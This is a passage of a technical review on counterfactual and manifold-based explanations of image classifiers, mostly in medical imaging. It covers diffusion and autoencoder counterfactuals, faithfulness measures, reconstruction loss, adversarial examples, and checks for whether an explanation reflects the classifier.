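4. Shift it back somewhat towards the original photograph.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until no noise remains.

Each image took a little over a minute on average. The results depended on the classifier used in step 3. An ordinary classifier's gradient can produce an image that looks much like the original, while an adversarially trained classifier's gradients produce clearer disease features. But adversarial training made the classifier considerably less accurate. The researchers therefore combined the two, using the adversarially trained classifier's gradient but rotating it when necessary to keep it within a fixed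 angle of the ordinary classifier's gradient. As a result, the counterfactual depends on three networks, although a user may want an explanation of only one.

Ophthalmologists and AI researchers then tried to tell the generated images from real ones. They could not do this for retina photographs, and they could classify the generated photographs by disease as well as real ones. They identified generated optical coherence tomography scans, which show the retina in cross-section, more often than chance, although these scans appeared realistic.

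This is strong evidence that the images are plausible, but it doesn't show that they explain the classifier. Ilanchezian and colleagues state that a classifier typically can't generate realistic images by itself, and that they use the diffusion model to make the images realistic.

*Healthy Counterfactual Generation via Diffusion Inpainting for Mammography Classification* (Garcia, Mourão and colleagues, 2026) generates counterfactuals without using a classifier. It trains a diffusion model on healthy mammograms only, then uses the model to replace the tissue inside boxes that mark lesions in other mammograms. A radiologist with more than 35 years of experience rated the realism of 70 generated images and 30 real healthy mammograms without knowing which were which. The generated images scored slightly lower, but the ratings overlapped widely, partly because the real images also got middling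 scores.

Six other radiologists rated 100 generated images, and found the replacements less convincing where the lesion had been large. Garcia and colleagues made these images as extra training data. With them, four classifiers detected between 0.6 and 1.3 percentage points more of the abnormal mammograms at a fixed specificity of 80 per cent. The images don't explain any of these classifiers, because no classifier influenced how they were made. We therefore can't judge from a radiologist's approval of a counterfactual whether the image reflects a classifier's reasoning.

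The encoder of a diffusion autoencoder compresses an image into a short code, and the decoder is a diffusion model that receives this code at every denoising step. The starting noise supplies fine detail that the code leaves out. If a search changes the code and keeps the noise fixed, the derivation with $JJ^{\top}$ applies again, with J as the Jacobian of the whole denoising process. *Diffusion Counterfactuals for Image Regressors* (2025) cites work by Atad and colleagues that uses such a model to explain medical image classifiers.

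Newer methods use existing large generators. *SCE-LITE-HQ* (2026) works with the compressed codes of a pretrained image generator. At time t of generation, the code is a mixture $z_t = a_t z_0 + b_t \varepsilon$ of a clean code $z_0$ and noise ε, and the method uses the classifier's gradient to steer the sequence of these mixtures. The formula covers both diffusion models and rectified flows, with $a_t = 1 - t$ and $b_t = t$ for rectified flows. *LeapFactual* (2025) and *CounterFlow* (2026) build counterfactuals with flow matching.

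### The source of the realism

Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, object to finding counterfactuals through the latent space of a separate generator. They argue that this shifts the task of learning what realistic data look like to the generator, so the counterfactual may reflect what the generator has learned instead of what the classifier has learned.

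They illustrate this with a handwritten 9 and a simple classifier that is more than 90 per cent accurate. Three methods turned the 9 into an image that was classified as a 7 with very high probability. The first searched the pixels and penalised distance from the original, and its result was almost indistinguishable from the 9. The second was meant to reduce the classifier's uncertainty and produced what looked like an adversarial example. The third, REVISE, produced a fairly convincing 7. Since all three were classified as 7s, we can't use the label alone to decide which is the best explanation.

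Altmeyer and colleagues therefore define two standards. A counterfactual for class c is plausible if it could have come from the true distribution of images in that class, p(x | c). It is faithful if it could have come from the distribution that the classifier itself has learned, $p_\theta(x \mid c)$. An ordinary classifier returns only scores, but its score for a class can serve as an unnormalised log density:

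$$p_\theta(x \mid c) \propto e^{f_c(x)}$$

To sample from this distribution, they start from a random image and repeatedly take a step up the score and add a little noise r:

$$x \leftarrow x + \frac{\epsilon^2}{2}\, \nabla f_c(x) + \epsilon\, r, \qquad r \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

Unfaithfulness is the average distance from the counterfactual to a set of such samples, and implausibility is its average distance to real images of the target class. For images, both distances use a measure of structural dissimilarity.

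Their own method, ECCCo, searches for a counterfactual x′ without a generative network. It minimises

$$\ell\big(f(x'), c\big) + \lambda_1\, \mathrm{dist}(x, x') - \lambda_2\, f_c(x') + \lambda_3\, \Omega(x')$$

The first two terms are the usual loss and distance penalty. The third rewards a high raw score, so that x′ is likely under the classifier's own distribution. The last penalises uncertainty using conformal prediction, which uses held-out data to find the labels the classifier can't reasonably rule out for an input. Ω grows with the number of those labels. A variant, ECCCo+, uses principal component analysis to restrict the search to the directions in which the data vary most.

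On MNIST, they compared these methods with REVISE and the two other searches for a simple fully connected network and for LeNet-5, a small convolutional network. Lower is better throughout:

| Method | Simple network, unfaithfulness | Simple network, implausibility | LeNet-5, unfaithfulness | LeNet-5, implausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECCCo | 0.243 | 0.420 | 0.248 | 0.387 |
| ECCCo+ | 0.246 | 0.306 | 0.248 | 0.310 |
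| REVISE | 0.248 | 0.301 | 0.248 | 0.301 |
| Low-uncertainty search | 0.247 | 0.303 | 0.250 | 0.289 |
| Pixel search with distance penalty | 0.247 | 0.344 | 0.249 | 0.335 |

For the simple network, ECCCo is the most faithful method, but it beats REVISE by only about 2 per cent, and its images are about 40 per cent less plausible. For LeNet-5, the two methods tie on faithfulness. Altmeyer and colleagues describe the overall evidence for ECCCo's faithfulness as strong, and the gaps are larger on tabular data. On housing data, for an ensemble of ordinary networks, ECCCo scored 3.69 and REVISE 3.96. But for handwritten digits, an almost unchanged 9 and a convincing 7 get nearly the same faithfulness score.

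### Samples from an ordinary classifier

The small differences on MNIST may reflect the samples more than the counterfactuals. An ordinary classifier is trained to separate classes, so a high score need not mean that an image is realistic. When Salvatore and colleagues started from random noise and followed an ordinary network's gradient, the resulting images varied in nearly all of the 3,072 dimensions. If images like these are the standard for a faithful 7, every recognisable digit is far from that standard, and roughly equally far.

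The sampling procedure adds to the problem. Altmeyer and colleagues drew ten samples for each counterfactual on the real datasets, using 500 steps with a gradient step of 1 and noise of standard deviation 0.01. To match the formula, a gradient step of 1 needs noise of standard deviation √2, or about 1.4. With a standard deviation of only 0.01, the procedure is close to plain gradient ascent. In effect, it samples from a distribution proportional to $e^{20{,}000 f_c(x)}$ instead of $e^{f_c(x)}$, so the samples come from around the peaks of the score.

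A deeper problem is that faithfulness in this sense depends on a property of the scores that has no effect on the classifier's decisions. As Srinivas and Fleuret pointed out, adding the same function $s(x)$ to every class's raw score leaves all predictions unchanged. But it multiplies $p_\theta(x \mid c)$ by $e^{s(x)}$, up to normalisation. If we choose $s(x) = \log p(x \mid c) - f_c(x)$, where $c$ is the class of 7s, samples for that class become realistic 7s. REVISE's counterfactual would then count as faithful and the almost unchanged 9 would not, although the classifier's predictions would be the same as before.

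The standard is fairer for classifiers that have also learned to generate data. Altmeyer and colleagues included joint energy models, whose training lowers the score of generated samples and raises that of real ones. For an ensemble of these models on the housing data, unfaithfulness was 1.40 with ECCCo, 1.28 with ECCCo+ and 1.39 with REVISE, compared with 1.71 with the pixel search. The generator and the classifier had learned similar things about the data, and using a separate generator did not measurably increase unfaithfulness.

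A related solution is to use one model for both classification and explanation. *Conditional Diffusion Models are Medical Image Classifiers that Provide Explainability and Uncertainty* (2025) classifies an image by using a diffusion model to reconstruct it under each possible diagnosis and choosing the diagnosis with the smallest error. The same model generates the counterfactuals, such as a melanoma changed in colour and intensity to become a healthy spot, so their realism comes from the model being explained. However, this only helps a hospital willing to replace its classifier with a diffusion model.

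The objection applies whichever measure is used. The classifier does label REVISE's image a 7, so the counterfactual is accurate in that respect. But the search changed many pixels at once, and the image does not show which changes were needed for this label and which the decoder added to keep the digit realistic.

### When the counterfactual does not depend on the classifier

A theorem by Artelt and Hammer (2020), in *Convex Density Constraints for Computing Plausible Counterfactual Explanations*, makes the objection precise without using any samples. They define a δ-plausible counterfactual as the point x′ closest to the input x that satisfies two conditions:

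$$h(x') = c \quad \text{and} \quad p(x', c) \ge \delta$$

Here h(x′) is the classifier's label, p(x′, c) is the true joint density of inputs and labels, and δ > 0 is the lowest density that counts as plausible. The theorem states that the first condition is redundant if the classifier is perfect. A perfect classifier gives the label c to every point where p(x′, c) is above zero, so any point that meets the second condition also meets the first. The counterfactual is then the closest plausible member of class c, and is the same for every perfect classifier.

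Suppose images have a single feature. Class A lies between −2 and −1, class B lies between 1 and 2, and the input is −1.5. One classifier switches from A to B at −0.8 and another at 0.8, so both classify all the data correctly. The closest point that each classifier labels B is just above its switching point, and so shows where that classifier switches. The closest plausible point labelled B is 1 for both classifiers, if the density there is high enough, and shows only where class B begins.

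A perfect classifier can exist only if no image could belong to either of two classes. Photographs of faint disease or badly written digits violate this condition. But Artelt and Hammer also proved a local version, which only requires the classifier to correctly label x and the closest plausible point of each other class. An accurate classifier will often meet this requirement for an ordinary image.

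They tested this on small images of handwritten digits, with a softmax regression (a linear classifier) and a decision tree, which work in very different ways. The density threshold was the target class's median density under an approximate density model. Without the density condition, the two classifiers had different counterfactuals, most of which looked like adversarial examples. Adding the condition made the counterfactuals nearly identical, with median distances from the original of 110 and 115. On a breast cancer dataset, the distances were 81 and 22, which suggests that at least one of the classifiers did not meet the local condition for most inputs.

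Artelt and Hammer present the result as convenient because a user can leave the classifier out of the calculation. But it is a serious problem for someone who wants to understand a particular classifier, because the plausible counterfactuals don't show that the linear model and the tree reach their decisions in different ways.

Latent searches do not exactly meet the theorem's definition. REVISE stops when the label changes, and a decoder with a connected latent space inevitably produces some images in the gap between two classes. The stopping point therefore still depends on the classifier's decision boundary. Requiring 99 per cent confidence or a stricter density threshold usually moves the result further into the target class, where accurate classifiers agree.

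The theorem also helps explain why Joshi and colleagues' experiment succeeded. The biased hair classifier was trained without any blond men or black-haired women, but the VAE was trained on a collection of faces that included both. On that full collection, which defined the manifold, the biased classifier was only 91.6 per cent accurate, compared with 99.3 per cent for the other classifier. If the collection had contained only black-haired men and blond women, both classifiers could have been perfect on it, and their plausible counterfactuals would then have been the same.

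## When the learned manifold gives a wrong explanation

The latent search could expose the biased hair classifier because its VAE was trained on both blond men and black-haired women. With a VAE trained on neither, even a fair classifier could have looked biased. An explanation can therefore go wrong because the generative model describes the data poorly. It can also go wrong when the generative model is good, if the classifier does something important on inputs away from the manifold.

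### A tilted tangent direction

In the bank example, an error of 0.01 in the tax rate was enough to hide discrimination. A similar calculation is possible for the generated digits, where ordinary gradients have an average tangent fraction of 0.31. Suppose a gradient v of length 1 has a part of 0.31 along a single tangent direction t and a part of 0.95 along a normal direction n. The autoencoder's estimate of t is off by 10 degrees, tilted towards n:

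$$\hat t = \cos(10^\circ)\, t + \sin(10^\circ)\, n$$

The projection of the gradient onto this estimate is then

$$\hat t \cdot v = 0.985 \times 0.31 + 0.174 \times 0.95 \approx 0.305 + 0.165 = 0.470$$

The true signal is 0.305. The other 0.165 comes from the normal component, which the projection should have removed, and it makes the projected gradient about 50% too long. With a tilt of 10 degrees in the opposite direction, the result is only 0.140, and beyond 18 degrees in that direction its sign reverses.

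With several tangent directions, the error can also change their order of importance. Suppose the gradient has a component of 0.24 along the direction that makes a digit lean and 0.20 along the direction that thickens its strokes. If only the thickness direction is tilted by 10 degrees towards n, its estimated component rises to 0.197 + 0.165, or about 0.36. Stroke thickness then appears more important than lean, although the classifier is more sensitive to lean.

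Random errors do much less harm. The digits have 1,014 normal directions, and a random one overlaps with n by only about 1/√1,014, or 0.03. A 10-degree tilt in a random direction therefore adds about 0.005 of spurious signal. Errors are more dangerous when they line up with the classifier's sensitivity, for example if the decoder draws stroke edges slightly wrong and the classifier depends heavily on edges. Robust training reduces this danger too. For a gradient with a tangent fraction of 0.68, the worst 10-degree tilt adds 0.127 of spurious signal to 0.670 of true signal.

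### Features the generator leaves out

An omission in the learned manifold removes part of the explanation entirely, whereas a tilt distorts it. If no change to the code makes a lesion appear or disappear in the decoder's output, the lesion is orthogonal to the learned manifold. Projection then sets the lesion's attribution to zero, and searching the latent space cannot add or remove the lesion, even if the classifier responds strongly to it.

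Ordinary training penalizes an autoencoder only slightly for leaving out small features. Suppose a lesion covers 5 by 5 pixels of a 224 by 224 X-ray and is brighter than its surroundings by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Leaving it out adds 25 × 0.04 = 1 to the squared error. An error of only 0.01 in the brightness of every pixel adds about 5. With a short code, the autoencoder therefore gets a lower error by reproducing the overall brightness accurately and leaving out the lesion.

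Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018) gave the best-known medical demonstration in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*. They trained networks to convert one type of brain MRI scan into another that shows the same anatomy with different contrast. One network, a CycleGAN, learns from unmatched examples by making its outputs resemble the target scans as a group. It erased tumours from the scans it converted when the target scans contained none, and added tumours to healthy brains when the target scans all contained them.

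The researchers detected this by using a separate classifier, which was 80 per cent accurate, to count the converted scans that still showed a tumour. They also compared each result pixel by pixel with the correct scan of the same brain, which they had because the data were synthetic. They needed this comparison because the classifier still gave the right label when some tumours shrank or grew. A network trained only to minimise pixel error was the least biased, but it too failed on tumours if its training data had none.

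These networks were translating images, not explaining a classifier, and the researchers chose extreme training sets to make the problem visible. But the same problem can occur with any generator used for explanation if its training data is missing a disease or a group of patients.

Omissions can be hard to notice because the rest of the image still looks good. In *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) studied GANs trained on photographs of churches and bedrooms. They used a segmentation network to label every pixel as one of 336 kinds of object, then compared 10,000 generated images with 10,000 real ones. People, cars and fences took up less of the generated church scenes than of the real ones. The generator usually left these objects out rather than drawing them badly.

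To confirm this for individual photographs, Bau and colleagues searched for the closest image that the later layers of the generator could produce. Those layers can produce everything the whole generator can, and more, so if they can't produce a person, the whole generator can't either. The reconstructions lacked large human figures that were clearly visible in the photographs.

### Evidence lost in reconstruction

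*Gifsplanation via Latent Shift* (Cohen, Brooks and colleagues, 2021) provides the most direct evidence from an explanation method in medical imaging. The method encodes a chest X-ray, moves the code by various distances along the classifier's gradient, and shows the decoded images as a short animation. The autoencoder uses 4,608 latent dimensions for images of 224 by 224 pixels.

Three existing classifiers gave a lower average probability of a finding when they were run on an autoencoder's plain reconstructions of X-rays instead of the originals. The average drop was 0.12 for images that had the finding and 0.04 for images that did not, with 500 images for each combination of classifier, finding and label. The autoencoder had apparently removed some of the evidence the classifiers were using.

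The drop in prediction after reconstruction varied widely. For images with an enlarged heart, one classifier's average prediction fell only from 0.60 to 0.57, while another's fell from 0.70 to 0.50. The second classifier's prediction for fluid around the lungs fell from 0.54 to 0.32, and an animation that starts from the reconstruction can't show what accounted for that 0.22 drop. The same autoencoder may therefore be adequate for explaining one classifier but not another.

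The animations also did little to reveal wrong predictions. Two radiologists rated their confidence in 240 predictions, half of them false positives, once with ordinary attribution maps and once with the new method. On a five-point scale, the new method raised their confidence in correct predictions by 0.15. Their confidence in false positives should have fallen if the method had exposed the errors, but it rose by 0.04, a change that was not statistically significant.

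In *A Diagnostic Gap Framework for Evaluating Reconstruction Fidelity in Weakly Supervised Mammography*, Bertrand and Cardei (2026) measured how much reconstructing 520 test images of breast lesions reduced fixed classifiers' ability to tell benign from malignant. They compared two autoencoders with a diffusion model that added noise up to half strength and then removed it. The classifiers' ranking score changed by at most 0.005 with the autoencoders but fell by 0.253 with the diffusion model. For masses, one kind of lesion, the diffusion model lowered the score from 0.802 to 0.461, which is worse than guessing.

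The diffusion model was fairly small and learned from only about 2,500 images, so a larger one would probably do better. The ranking score also depended on the noise strength, hardly changing at 0.05 but falling by 0.062 at 0.2 and by 0.292 at 0.7. The diffusion method for retina photographs adds noise up to the halfway point, so it could also lose some of the classifier's evidence, although its model was trained on far more images.

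The good result for the autoencoders calls for some caution because they had a skip connection, which carries fine detail from the encoder to the decoder and bypasses the code, so the experiment does not test a narrow code. They also received the correct class label, which could have helped them restore signs of the diagnosis. Even so, reconstruction changed between 10 and 16 per cent of the benign or malignant predictions. Attribution maps for the original and the reconstruction had a structural similarity of only 0.59 to 0.76, so reconstruction changed which parts of the image the classifier relied on even when its overall accuracy stayed the same.

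### Large codes and narrow codes

An autoencoder can preserve the information a classifier needs. In *The Learnability Gap in Medical Latent Diffusion*, Dombrowski, Nützel and Kainz (2026) tested five autoencoders, including those of Stable Diffusion and Flux, on X-rays, skin photographs, CT scans and heart ultrasound. Classifiers trained on the reconstructions did about as well overall as classifiers trained on the originals.

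This result is weaker than it looks because each classifier could adapt. If a reconstruction removes one sign of a disease, a newly trained classifier can learn to use another, but the existing classifier that needs explaining can't. The overall comparison also hides a drop in balanced accuracy on chest X-rays, from 0.263 to 0.205, with the medical autoencoder MedVAE. MedVAE also reconstructed these X-rays much less precisely than the other autoencoders did.

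Large codes like Stable Diffusion's preserve detail but have too many tangent directions, while a narrow code loses more of the image. *Generative Latent Representations of 3D Brain MRI for Multi-Task Downstream Analysis* (2026) compared VAEs with latent grids of 24, 12 and 3 cells a side. Smaller grids gave worse reconstructions, and quality dropped most on brain scans from datasets not used in training. People whose scans least resemble the training data may therefore get the least reliable explanations.

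One response is to do without a generator. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) builds counterfactuals from causal explanations already observed for the classifier, so every change has a known source.

### Swapping the generator in GRAIL

*GRAIL* (Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the choice of generator matters when explaining classifiers of time series, such as recordings of heartbeats. The method divides a signal into meaningful regions and calculates Owen values, a version of Shapley values for features arranged in groups. When a region is left out, a generator replaces it with a plausible segment.

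The researchers measured faithfulness as the rank correlation between each region's attribution and the change in the classifier's output when they removed that region. In the on-manifold version of the test, a generator replaces the removed region. In the off-manifold version, a splice replaces it. They tried three generators on synthetic signals:

| Generator | On-manifold faithfulness | Off-manifold faithfulness |
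|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 0.662 | −0.092 |
| Conditional VAE | 0.610 | 0.335 |
| Diffusion model | 0.430 | 0.439 |

The Gaussian process, a statistical model that draws random smooth curves, came first in one test and last in the other. The diffusion model's on-manifold score of 0.430 is hard to interpret because the model was slow and used only 16 random orders of the regions instead of 128. Menadjiev and colleagues warn that this score has not converged. The gap between the first two generators is also small compared with the variation between runs. Changing how the signal was divided into regions had a larger effect, since the Gaussian process scored only 0.510 when an algorithm had to find the regions.

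A separate check showed that the Gaussian process generator was poorly calibrated, a fault that the faithfulness scores had not revealed. If a generator is well calibrated, 10 per cent of real values fall below its predicted 10th percentile, half fall below its predicted median, and so on. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance measures the largest gap between the predicted and actual shares. It was between 0.23 and 0.40 for the Gaussian process, the only generator checked in this way. A distance of 0.40 could mean, for example, that 90 per cent of real values fell below the predicted median.

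The scores did not reflect this because they depend mainly on the average effect of replacing a region. A generator that gets the typical segment roughly right can lead to a correct ranking of the regions even if its segments vary far too much or too little. The on-manifold test also uses generated replacements, so it can share the errors of the explanation it evaluates. The generator fitted synthetic signals worse than real heartbeats, yet GRAIL's main on-manifold score was higher on the synthetic signals (0.872 against 0.828). A high faithfulness score is therefore poor evidence that the generator has learned the data.

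### Adversarial examples

An explanation based on even a perfect generator would leave out how the classifier behaves away from the manifold. This behaviour can matter, as in adversarial examples, where a barely visible change to an image makes the classifier fail.

Suppose the gradient has length 1 and a tangent fraction of 0.31. A small step of length ε along the gradient changes the score by ε. A step of the same length along the gradient's normal part changes it by 0.95ε, while the best tangent step changes it by 0.31ε. Tangent projection therefore removes the direction in which an attacker could get 95 per cent of the maximum effect.

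Some methods deliberately leave out pixels that the classifier responds to. Cohen, Brooks and colleagues describe their aim as the opposite of an adversarial attack, and use the decoder to keep what they call spurious pixels from changing. This gives clearer pictures of a disease, but a hospital that wants to know whether tiny changes could alter a diagnosis needs an explanation that includes those pixels.

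### Invisible patterns that predict the class

Adversarial patterns can look like mere faults in the classifier. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, showed that some of them carry real information about the class. Their main experiment worked as follows:

1. Take a photograph, for example of a dog, and choose another class at random, such as cat.
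2. Change the photograph very slightly so that a trained network classifies it as a cat.
3. Label the changed photograph "cat", although it still looks like a dog.
4. Do this for the whole training set, then train a new network on the result.
5. Test the new network on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

The labels in the new training set look random to a person, but the new network correctly classified about 63 per cent of ordinary CIFAR-10 test photographs, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. In a stricter version, every dog received the same wrong label, so the visible content was consistently associated with the wrong class. The network trained on this version still classified about 44 per cent of the test photographs correctly. It must have learned from the invisible patterns, which must also occur in ordinary photographs.

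This is a problem for the argument that explanations should stay on the manifold. A pattern that occurs in real photographs and helps predict their class is part of the data, even if nobody can see it. An autoencoder may still leave it out, in which case the pattern is on the true manifold but off the learned one.

A feature that barely affects an autoencoder's reconstruction error can be almost enough on its own to classify an image. Suppose a faint pattern raises or lowers each of the 3,072 values in a small colour photograph by 0.005, with the signs reversed between two classes, and random sensor noise has a standard deviation of 0.02 per value. A linear classifier that multiplies each value by the pattern's sign and adds up the results gets a signal of 15.4 and noise with a standard deviation of about 1.1, so it can separate the classes almost perfectly if nothing else in the photograph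 resembles the pattern. But if the autoencoder's typical error is 0.03 per value, leaving out the pattern accounts for less than 3 per cent of its squared error.

The pattern's direction may still be normal to the true manifold at a particular photograph. If the pattern's strength varies among real dogs, changing it slightly gives another realistic dog, so the direction is tangent to the manifold. If all dogs have the pattern at the same strength, changing it moves the image off the manifold, even though the pattern still distinguishes dogs from cats. The experiment does not show which case holds. Giving a dog a cat's pattern could also combine two features that are realistic separately but not together.

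Later work limits how far the finding extends. In *Adversarial Examples Are Just Bugs, Too* (2019), Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not transfer to other networks, and a new network learns nothing useful about the classes from them. Some adversarial examples are therefore just faults of one classifier. A likely source of such faults is the random weights that training leaves untouched in the normal directions. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), Li, Wang and colleagues found that the invisible patterns are much less useful for methods that learn without labels, including diffusion models. This makes it more likely that a generative model trained without labels will miss patterns a classifier depends on.

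### Adversarial examples on the manifold

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, studied where adversarial examples lie relative to the data manifold. They generated images of letters from known factors, so they knew the manifold, and used generative models to approximate it for handwritten characters, clothing and faces. They found that ordinary adversarial examples left the manifold, but that searching the latent space produced small, realistic changes that also fooled the classifier.

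They argue that these on-manifold examples are ordinary mistakes, since a test set could contain the same images. Training on them improved accuracy on new images, but resistance to ordinary attacks was largely a separate property. A latent-space explanation could therefore help a user find these mistakes but miss the classifier's weakness to ordinary attacks.

*Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2022) compared on-manifold and off-manifold attacks using two approximations of the data manifold. On real datasets, on-manifold attacks succeeded more often, even against adversarially trained networks. This contradicts the view that a classifier's weaknesses lie mostly off the manifold. However, the result depends on how good the approximations are, since an image that leaves an approximate manifold may still lie on the true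 one.

Newer attacks use diffusion models. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) encodes an X-ray with a VAE, adds noise to the code, removes the noise using a text description as guidance, and decodes the result. The paper states that this keeps the changes on the diffusion model's manifold and so preserves a realistic appearance. However, the decoder guarantees only that the system can produce the image, not that a real patient could have such an X-ray. An attack that alters the anatomy may also have changed the correct diagnosis.

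### Changed conditions of use

Inputs can also leave the training manifold without an attacker, for example when a hospital buys a new scanner, a clinic treats a different group of patients, or a new disease appears. Classifier responses that never affected a prediction on the training data can then determine the result, as when a change in the tax rate made the bank's otherwise equivalent classifiers give different predictions.

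Suppose we use the autoencoder that learned two-pixel images, in which the second pixel is always twice as bright as the first, to explain a classifier whose score is 3x₁ − x₂. The ordinary image (0.3, 0.6) has a score of 0.3. A new scanner brightens the first pixel by 0.2, which changes the image to (0.5, 0.6) and triples the score to 0.9. The autoencoder reconstructs this image as (0.34, 0.68), which has a score of only 0.34. An explanation based on the reconstruction can't show that the scanner caused the change, because it starts from an almost normal image and score.

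Retraining the generator on images from the new scanner or patients would help, but only after someone notices that the conditions have changed.

### Checks a user can run

The easiest check is to reconstruct the image and run the same classifier on both versions without retraining it, since retraining can hide what the reconstruction lost. Users should compare scores for individual images as well as overall accuracy, because Bertrand and Cardei found that many predictions changed while the ranking score stayed almost the same. Comparing the attribution maps also helps.

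If the scores differ, the user can report the difference as part of the prediction that the generator can't explain. GRAIL treats whatever its generator fails to reproduce as an extra feature with its own attribution. For an image, this feature would be the original minus the reconstruction. Equal scores are reassuring but not conclusive, because a decoder can reproduce an image well and still have the wrong tangent directions at that image.

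A second check is to vary the number of dimensions in the latent code. Cohen, Brooks and colleagues did this for a classifier that detects enlarged hearts. With a large code, the animation showed scattered changes that did not clearly alter the heart. With a smaller code, the heart visibly grew and shrank, but the smallest codes lost details such as the ribs. Larger codes produced worse animations but maps that overlapped better with the boxes experts had drawn, so overlap is not a safe way to choose the size. A conclusion that holds over a wide range of sizes is more credible than one that appears at a single size. Agreement among only very large codes means little, because they remove hardly anything from the gradient.

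The user can also swap the generator and keep the classifier fixed. If one generator's counterfactual changes the heart and another's changes the lungs, at least part of the explanation comes from the generators. Some disagreement is normal even among methods that use no generator. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Agreement is also limited evidence, because two generators trained on the same images can leave out the same rare disease, so at least one generator should have different training data.

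Using one autoencoder to explain several classifiers shows what the classifiers contribute to the explanations. In the chest X-ray study, one classifier appeared to use mostly one side of the heart, and another appeared to use both sides in the same X-ray. The autoencoder can't account for that difference, although it may have hidden other differences between the classifiers.

Randomizing the classifier's weights tests whether an explanation depends on what the network has learned. The usual procedure replaces the weights with random numbers one layer at a time, starting from the output, and compares each new map with the original. The maps from the latent-shift method changed faster than those from the three gradient methods tested. One of those methods, guided backpropagation, gave very similar maps even after much of the network had been randomized. Maps that barely change in this test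 reflect the image more than the classifier. But a method that passes can still be wrong, because its maps can depend on the weights and leave out an important feature.

The most demanding check is to plant a feature with a known effect. The user adds a small mark to most training images of one class, trains a classifier, and confirms that it uses the mark by testing it on images where the mark and the class are unrelated. The explanation should then reveal the mark. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) gives an example of a counterfactual that makes a watermark more opaque and leaves the object unchanged. The paper calls this a false counterfactual because the watermark has no causal connection to the class, but it may still describe the classifier accurately.

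A control is necessary because some methods highlight any visible mark. Watermarks on photographs of cats and dogs got about the same attribution whether or not the classifier had learned to rely on them. Comparing the results with those for a second classifier, trained with the mark equally common in every class, shows whether the attribution depends on what the classifier learned. GRAIL passed a test of this kind with three extra inputs. A shortcut had an average attribution of 0.501, an informative input 0.390, and an irrelevant one 0.063, which was indistinguishable from zero. But these inputs were single numbers outside the signal, so the test provides little evidence about the generator that replaces parts of the signal.

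For medical images, the suspected feature may already be in the data. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) studied classifiers whose training data linked the X-ray view to fluid around the lungs. If the test set has the same link, accuracy can't reveal that a classifier relies on the view, but changing the view in a counterfactual can. Reliance measured this way was 0.593 with the strongest link, and it fell to 0.115 when the researchers added counterfactual images to the training data. The test requires that someone suspect the right variable in advance and that the generator can change it without changing the disease.

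The planted mark should be about as large and as common as the feature the user is worried about. A decoder that reproduces a large watermark may still erase a lesion five pixels wide. The generator should also be trained on the same data as in normal use. If the user retrains it on marked images, the test shows only that it can reproduce a mark it was trained on, but the real scanner mark or rare disease may be missing from the data it is normally trained on.
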